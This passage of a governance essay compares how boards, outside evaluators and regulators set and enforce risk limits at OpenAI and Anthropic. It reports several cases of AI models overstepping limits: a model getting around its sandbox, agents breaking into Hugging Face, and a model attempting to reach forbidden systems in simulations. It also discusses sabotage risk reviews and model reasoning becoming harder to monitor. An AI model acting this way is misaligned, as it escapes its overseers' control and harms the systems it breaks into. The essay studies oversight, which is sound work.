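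Executives therefore write the first draft even in the model case, so it matters a good deal what the board's approval involves. At some banks, senior managers approved the statement and the board merely "received" or "noted" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that boards that had to approve the statement tended to understand it better. It advised supervisors to read board minutes for signs that directors had rubber-stamped what managers gave them.

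A board needs at least three things to do this job:

- **A measurable limit.** The principles call for limits that are not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective", and for some way of assessing even risks that nobody can quantify. If no result would count as a breach, the risk officer has nothing to report.
- **Its own source of information.** Directors need to hear from people whose careers don't depend on the executives they are checking.
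- **The power to enforce the limit.** Silicon Valley Bank's limits on interest rate risk did little good, because the bank repeatedly broke them.

Banks set their risk appetite within a "risk capacity", which depends largely on the losses they can absorb before breaking capital rules. This part of the scheme has no equivalent at an AI company. Directors can work out how large a lawsuit the company could survive, but they can't use that to determine how many deaths would be tolerable.

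### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

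The directors had the legal power to remove Sam Altman. They lost because almost all employees refused to accept the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for it and then signed the employees' letter. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Staff who run a company's controls can evidently stop its board from enforcing a decision if enough of them act together.

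Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She said directors therefore couldn't tell how well those processes worked, and that the board learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT.

In 2025, The Wall Street Journal published more detail in an extract from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to Hagey, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the evidence and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors found out about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody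 had mentioned it.

Most of this account comes from one side of a dispute. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts are compatible, because directors can lose trust in an executive's reports about safety without objecting to any particular product.

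The case is therefore a poor example of a board enforcing a risk limit. OpenAI had no published limit to enforce until the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* came out a month later. But the case is good evidence that directors who depend on the chief executive for information may not discover that a safety process has failed, and that a board whose main sanction is dismissal may be unable to use it.

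### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors now have a less drastic option than dismissing the chief executive. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the board's Safety and Security Committee as overseeing major releases, with authority to delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The board had set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

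The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety commitments before agreeing not to oppose the change. Under those commitments, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation and can halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

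The committee can therefore apply a stricter tolerance than the one in OpenAI's documents. It is unknown whether it has ever done so. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee has a weaker role when OpenAI changes the written rules. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI has material changes "presented" to the committee "for oversight". When executives only present a change, it can go ahead unless the directors object, whereas an approval requirement would keep the old rule in force until they voted.

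Suppose executives want to reclassify a hacking ability from the top risk tier to the middle one. With an approval rule, they would have to persuade the committee first. With the existing rule, the new classification might already be in use when the committee hears of it, because the framework doesn't require the presentation to come before the change. The directors could still press for a reversal, but they would be asking staff to undo a decision rather than refusing to approve it. This closely resembles the "received" or "noted" practice that the Financial Stability Board thought left bank directors less well informed.

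The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also receives these changes. It has the oversight role for the purposes of EU law because the subsidiary is legally the provider of OpenAI's models in Europe. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so the Irish board is in a weak position to resist the parent's decisions.

The committee's information has improved since 2023. Leadership briefs it on the safety tests for major releases, and it can require reports under the *Preparedness Framework*. But it still learns about a model mostly through tests that OpenAI's staff chose and ran. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and directors relying on the company's estimate would have done the same.

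### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that assesses the dangers from its models and explains why it considers those dangers justified. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on training and release, and only then send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

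Sending the criticism along with the report is a useful safeguard because it lets directors see what the company's own experts doubted. Directors also receive quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be among its recipients.

A report covers models released up to a cut-off date, which may be 30 days before publication. A model released the day after the cut-off is not covered until the next report, which could be almost seven months away. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the company itself makes that judgement.

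The board and the Trust have the power of approval in one situation. Both must explicitly approve the report if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Requiring this extra approval makes sense because such an argument relies on a comparison with other companies, and the Financial Stability Board warned banks against basing limits strictly on comparisons with their peers.

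However, the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls about its interpretation. One of the two executives who want to go ahead may therefore also decide whether the argument's role was major, and so whether the directors get a vote. The directors could challenge that decision after reading the report, but the company might have released the model by then.

Even when the directors vote, they must judge whether an argument is convincing, because they have no figure to assess. They could easily approve a series of reports that each accept slightly more risk than the last. A bank director would at least notice such a trend when comparing loss estimates with a limit.

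### What the Trust can find out

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic may withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The versions of the policy that took effect in May and July 2026 did not change these powers.

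The July version did narrow another route by which bad news might reach the directors. Anthropic previously had to give unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said its growth made it sensible to restrict highly sensitive information, but fewer people can now notice if a crucial detail is wrong.

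Directors can learn things from an outside review that they would not have learned from the executives. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR examined that part of the report and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. A director with only the company's version would have read a confident conclusion without METR's criticism.

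The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least do so next time. The trustees may have been satisfied with what they had seen rather than passive. But directors and trustees tend to need outside help most when all the information they get from inside the company looks fine.

The timing of a review also limits its value. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. A critical review can therefore arrive after the executives have acted. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and says it may make this a requirement.

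### Who controls Anthropic's board

The Trust's greatest power is over the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one is for sale.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
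|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

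If the Trust thinks executives are accepting too much risk, it can replace the directors it chose, and a new majority could replace the chief executive. Investors who want faster releases can't outvote it, and the trustees have no shares that would gain value from a launch. But OpenAI's board had similar authority over its chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's trustees would also have to consider whether staff would accept such a decision.

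Executives remain influential on Anthropic's board. Chief executive Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. Because the founders hold more than half the general vote, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may opt out of the requirement that most directors be independent.

Lichtenberg reports that the founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but amendments can change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people who build the models and run the safeguards have a formal say in who oversees them. Many of them are also shareholders who would gain from a successful launch.

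Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can see that a chief executive is withholding information without understanding a biological weapons test, but they need someone who understands the test before they can approve a report that relies on it.

### What Delaware law requires directors to know

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's business arm. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, Delaware courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and compliance problems to them. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk.

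The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss safety regularly, and that managers had no procedure for bringing safety problems to it. After the first crash, the board waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional.

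The court found these allegations strong enough for the case against the directors to proceed. Safety was "mission critical" for an aircraft maker, so occasional reports when managers chose to give them were not enough. The regulators' certification of the aircraft did not help the directors either, because dealing with a regulator is management's job and doesn't inform the board.

The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so it had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. The parties settled for $237.5 million before trial, and the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

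An AI company whose board never asked about severe misuse or loss of control would have trouble distinguishing its case from Boeing's. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's regular briefings are the kind of monitoring system the court found missing at Boeing. But shareholders usually win such cases only if directors acted in bad faith, for example by making no effort to monitor a central risk or by knowingly ignoring warnings. A board that receives regular reports and then accepts a lot of risk has probably met its duty to monitor.

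Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to bad mortgages, because deciding how much risk to take is the directors' job. When a statute requires an AI company to follow its own safety framework, as California's does for the largest developers, safety looks more like Boeing's problem than Citigroup's. Where no law applies, a court could treat a risky release as a business decision.

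The people a model might harm can't sue to enforce this duty. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, to recover the company's losses. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects, but Delaware law doesn't let those people sue directors who balance them badly.

### When the board enters the decision

A board can set the company's risk tolerance, approve one that executives chose, or learn afterwards how much risk the company took. The board's role varies with the type of decision, even within one company.

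| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the written policy | The committee sees material changes to the legal framework, without a stated right of approval | Executives propose and the board approves, after consulting the Trust |
| Releasing a model | Leadership decides, and the committee can delay or halt the release | Two executives decide, then inform the board and the Trust |
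| Relying heavily on marginal risk | The legal framework has no special rule for the board | The board and the Trust must both approve |
| Choosing tests and filter settings | Mostly staff | Mostly staff |

Anthropic's board comes closest to setting risk tolerance when it votes on the policy, although executives write the proposal. It learns about most releases after the decision. OpenAI's committee has more power over individual releases but less over the rules. Since neither board has a numerical risk limit to enforce, both mostly ratify other people's judgments that a risk is acceptable.

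GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to getting board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. This would take little effort and would ensure that the directors saw the case for such a model before its release. Frequent releases make this harder, since OpenAI's two Astra launches came only about two months apart and most directors are part-time. A board that had to approve each model in a few days, using only the executives' summary, would probably approve almost all of them.

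Directors could have more influence if they chose among several risk limits in advance, much as executives could choose among filter settings. The risk officer would then have a definite limit to report against, and anyone who later wanted to exceed it would have to ask the board to accept more risk.

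## Auditors and outside evaluators: checking against a standard set by others

Directors who doubt what executives tell them can ask an outsider to check. Auditing looks like the clearest case of someone who runs a control without owning the risk tolerance. A financial auditor doesn't write the accounting rules or choose the company's investments, and gives an opinion only on whether the accounts follow the rules. Auditors call an independent opinion of this kind assurance. In AI, an outsider might have to answer any of three questions:

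- Compliance: did the company follow its own policy?
- Measurement: are its tests and estimates sound?
- Acceptability: is the remaining risk low enough to go ahead?

An auditor can judge whether a developer complied with its policy without choosing a limit only if the policy makes clear what would violate it. For example, Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Anyone with the dates could have confirmed this, although Anthropic thought even that deadline was ambiguously defined. An outsider would have had more trouble confirming that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, because someone must first decide which techniques count as basic.

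Most policies are harder to check than a deadline. Stelling and colleagues found that companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development, which makes it difficult to tell whether they have kept their commitments. If a policy requires safeguards that reduce risk "to an acceptable level", an auditor can accept the company's judgment of what is acceptable, but the resulting opinion is worth very little. Otherwise the auditor has to decide what is acceptable, which means setting the limit.

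Anthropic avoids much of this difficulty in its yearly compliance check. According to GovAI, a third party reviews whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. A reviewer can confirm from records that a report came out on time or that staff could complain anonymously. But a company could pass such a check every year while taking more and more risk.

A reviewer who is asked whether a risk is acceptable can't stay neutral. The reviewer is only an adviser if the company can ignore the answer, but has a veto and co-owns the risk tolerance if the company won't release a model until the reviewer agrees that the risk is acceptable.

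### Materiality in financial auditing

An expert can find errors in a test without saying how much risk is too much, but no test is free of errors, so the expert also has to decide which ones matter. Financial auditors have a formal method for this, called materiality. Under international auditing standards, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions people make using the accounts.

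When they plan their work, auditors turn that definition into a figure, often about 5% of profit before tax. For a company with a pre-tax profit of £200 million, that would be £10 million. The auditor then looks for errors using a lower figure, perhaps £7.5 million, because several small errors can add up to a large one. If the auditor finds that profit is overstated by £6 million and managers refuse to correct it, the auditor may still approve the accounts.

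Standard-setters write the accounting rules, but the auditor chooses the £10 million threshold. A lower threshold would protect investors better and make the audit more expensive, because the auditor would have to examine more transactions. So even a financial auditor sets a tolerance, but it is for errors in information. An auditor who accepts the £6 million error is not judging whether the company's investments were too risky.

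A fixed percentage isn't always enough to judge whether an error matters. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that a small error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. A small error in a model's test score can also matter when the score is near a threshold. In Anthropic's biological weapons trial, the group using Claude Opus 4 was seven percentage points short of the company's limit, so a grading error of that size could have changed the result. The group using Claude Sonnet 4 was more than 27 points short, so the same error would have made no difference. An evaluator can do this calculation only when the company has stated a limit, and otherwise has to judge how large an error matters.

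### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, which tests AI models and studies their risks, has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Anthropic gave METR unredacted text for both reviews.

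METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, a third review, best shows what an outsider can add. METR sorted problems by a method much like materiality, calling a problem minor if it was very unlikely to change Anthropic's main conclusion, significant if it created meaningful uncertainty but didn't overturn the conclusion, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion. It found several significant problems and no critical ones.

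Most of the problems concerned Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Anthropic contacted the five people whose first answers suggested a higher risk. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. The survey's title named the threshold the company hoped to rule out, and the most important question came under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

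METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the report's evidence didn't establish this. The lowest survey answer was a chance below 50%, so METR also recommended adding one for below 1%, which is closer to "very low". This is a sensible correction to the measurement, but it also begins to put a number on a phrase that Anthropic had left undefined. METR was therefore helping to define the limit as well as checking the evidence.

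METR agreed partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. The evidence from use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. Before the release, METR would have had a much weaker basis for agreeing, and it said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence.

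Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, though it did neither. A veto is still a serious weakness, because readers may see only the reviews that a company is willing to tolerate. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR wants future companies to be able to remove sensitive details but not to block a review.

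The review led to a correction. METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one employee hadn't answered the question, and published a second version of its review that took this into account. METR (2026) recommended reading the original version, which assessed the report as Anthropic first wrote it. But the reviews came out on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released the model, and no finding in them could have forced the company to withdraw it.

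Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request one and must approve the reviewers. According to GovAI, the requirement applies when a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic also considers its report significantly redacted. The reviewer then assesses, among other things, whether the redacted material changes the report's conclusions. Anthropic argues that broader reviews aren't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do them. GovAI replies that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" until such organisations exist, and that a commitment to hire them would help to create them.

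### Testing several companies at once

METR had more editorial freedom in a pilot study. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine unpublished evidence. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide what METR disclosed from their unpublished evidence, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

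That arrangement protects trade secrets without letting a company suppress criticism. METR also stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions. That statement also relies on a judgment of materiality, because readers have to trust METR to decide what is important.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from many developers under voluntary access agreements. It has said it is not a regulator and cannot certify a system as safe. It publishes test results on GPT-6 Astra and other models, but it doesn't decide whether companies release the models.

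If the institute ran its own hacking test on a model and reached the same rating as the developer, outsiders would have more reason to trust the developer's measurements. But if the testers had turned off the safeguards to see everything the model could do, outsiders would learn little about whether the model was safe to release.

The table compares these arrangements with the audit of a company listed on a US stock exchange.

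| Review | Access | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Automatic effect of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | The company's books and records | The company | The board's audit committee, often with a shareholder vote | The SEC generally won't accept the accounts |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Draft reports and some unpublished evidence | METR, from donations | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval since April 2026 | None |
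| METR's study of four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and unpublished evidence | METR, from donations | Each company agreed to take part | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, by voluntary agreement | The UK government | The institute chooses its tests, but companies grant access | None |

Financial auditors have the most obvious conflict of interest, because the company they check pays them. Yet of the bad findings in the table, only an auditor's automatically stops anything. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but both it and the institute still need the companies' goodwill, because an evaluator who criticises a company too harshly could lose access to its next model. An AI company could therefore improve outside review more by guaranteeing access and agreeing in advance what a bad finding will trigger than by changing who pays.

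### Is OpenAI's condition for resuming work circular?

An outsider who wanted to check OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 would have had a more basic problem, because the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't refer to any description of suitable safeguards for models that reach its Critical threshold. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For models at the lower High threshold, the framework refers to appendices that describe suitable safeguards.

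A critic objected in 2026 that this condition is circular. OpenAI can resume work when its safeguards are good enough for a Critical model, but it hasn't published the standard they must meet. Even if the company's board committee followed the process perfectly, outsiders would learn nothing about how much risk it had accepted.

The condition need not be circular inside OpenAI, because staff could write a demanding standard and then try to meet it. But an auditor who can't see the standard can confirm only that the right people approved the safeguards. And if staff write the standard after they have seen how well the safeguards work, they can hardly fail it. Read literally, the condition also lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, before anyone has built them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during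 development, which closes that gap but leaves "sufficiently" undefined.

OpenAI had already made one decision of this kind. In July, it disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox. It later restored limited access because new monitoring caught considerably more of the model's earlier misbehaviour in a replay. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity, but it had published no standard for how many misses were acceptable.

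OpenAI has published a good deal since then. On 18 August, it set out security requirements for its research systems. For example, taking over a single workload should not give an attacker or model unauthorized internet access. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools.

On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical cyber model must cover both misuse by people and unauthorised harmful actions by the model. It also reported that, in simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't say what result would have stopped it from releasing Astra. Even 300 simulations without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate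 of up to about 1%.

The order of events made outside checking harder. By the time the public learned that Astra had definitely crossed the threshold, OpenAI had already restarted a large training run and decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. In August, OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. Those tests could show whether Astra was Critical, but not whether its safeguards met the standard, which was undefined.

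OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch unauthorised actions. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, according to the system card, the model's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. An auditor could verify the decline but would need a published minimum to tell whether it broke the Critical standard.

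OpenAI's later publications left this open. In its September guidelines for training, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices. It then proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. This could reduce the disadvantage to a company that holds back, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass the check.

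OpenAI has only partly answered the objection. An auditor could now check whether the company monitors the runs it promised to monitor and whether staff respond to serious alerts within 30 minutes. But OpenAI hasn't said which of its controls make up the Critical standard or how well they have to work. The company has written that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

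Companies have fair reasons not to publish every detail. Attackers could learn from an exact description of the safeguards, and a company could train a model to pass a known test. A pass mark set in 2023 would probably have suited Astra badly. But a company can still fix its standard before it sees the results. OpenAI could give a confidential copy to an outside reviewer, who would later report whether the safeguards met the standard and whether OpenAI had changed it. The reviewer could then properly judge compliance, but the public would still have to trust that the standard was strict enough.

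## Regulators: setting the limit or enforcing one written by companies

A government can write a safety standard itself, so that companies don't decide how strict it is. Nuclear, workplace and aviation regulators have done this for decades, and they publish their numerical limits. For advanced AI, lawmakers in California and the European Union chose instead to have each company write its own limit and the government check that the company keeps to it.

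### Limits that regulators set themselves

In August 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals that called for people living near a reactor to bear "no significant additional risk". For someone within a mile of a plant, the NRC said the chance of prompt death in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in any other kind of accident. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year.

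The NRC chose the 0.1% by judgment, since no calculation could have produced it. It reasoned that at this ratio people near a plant would have no special cause for concern. It published a draft in 1982 and tried the goals out for two years before adopting them. In practice, its staff often use a simpler stand-in, that a reactor core should suffer serious damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. With about 100 reactors, that allows one damaged core per century. The goals guide the NRC when it writes rules, but an operator doesn't break the law merely by missing one.

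Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published figures for tolerable risk from nuclear power in 1988, after the inspector at a public inquiry into a planned reactor recommended doing so. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to other industries. HSE normally rules out any activity whose risk is above an upper limit, whatever the benefits. Between that limit and the much lower level that HSE calls broadly acceptable, a risk is allowed only if the employer has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

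| Limit | Figure | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear: prompt death, within a mile | About 5 in 10 million per year | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| US nuclear: cancer death, within ten miles | About 2 in a million per year | 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes |
| UK: death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | About the most that workers in dangerous jobs ordinarily accept |
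| UK: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Ten times stricter, because other people impose the risk |
| UK: one accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year for a major industrial site | What society had tolerated around the fuel depots of Canvey Island |
| Aviation: one type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion flight-hours | Derived from past accident rates |

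"Reasonably practicable" has a fairly exact meaning in English law. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people, and a new valve would halve that chance for 40 years. The valve would save an average of 50 × 0.00005 × 40 = 0.1 lives. If the regulator values a life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. If it also treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the company must fit the valve unless it costs more than £2 million.

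The plant in this example is already within HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, but the company still has to buy the valve. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. So the state sets the upper limit and the rule for weighing cost against safety, while the company estimates the risk and has to defend its estimate. AI companies make similar trade-offs when they set a misuse filter, but they decide for themselves how much to give up for a given reduction in risk.

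Aviation regulators derived their limit from past accident rates. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them, so the regulators set a target of one such accident per 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, which limited each to one per billion flight-hours. An aircraft with 1,000 such ways to fail could meet every individual limit and still reach ten times the overall target rate.

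These regulators could all compare a new risk with a record of old ones, and engineers could build up an estimate from parts whose failure rates they had measured. AI regulators have much less evidence of either kind. They could still copy the British figure for accidents that kill 50 or more. California's law on advanced AI uses almost the same severity but gives no probability. If the state allowed each of five developers a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of such an event, the public would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. Nobody could yet show whether a given model met the limit, so the figure would be more useful for showing the public how much risk the state accepts than for approving releases.

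### Limits that companies write and the state enforces

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't specify what any threshold should be.

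A company can also change its limit. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law therefore seems to let a company loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser one and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The company must still publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the state, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

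In SB 53, California did write some limits of its own on what companies must report. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside the definition, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

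Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to collect evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that writing rules too early could entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and public bodies check their claims. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and says a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks.

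ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch". A regulator that relies on tips will mostly learn about failures that people outside the company could see.

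The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further. A company that signs it must define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria must include measurable tiers, at least one of which the company's models have not yet reached, and the company must add a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or recall a model.

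The word "justify" gives the Commission a basis for challenging a company's criteria that California lacks. The AI Act itself requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so in principle the Commission could decide that a company followed its criteria perfectly but that the criteria were too lax. The Commission would then have to explain what would have been strict enough, and in doing so it would start to set the limit.

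### The Midas Project's complaints

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent public accusation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The model was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, and the framework required extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

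OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

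OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it had written the rule, interpreted it on release day and designed the test used to decide whether the rule applied. A court could check OpenAI's interpretation against the text of the rule more easily than it could evaluate the test.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year. Its new complaint was about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with SB 53. The framework defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation but defines no tiers for it. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tier for any of its major releases since May: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6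 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project objected that the *Preparedness Framework* has no assessment for loss of control.

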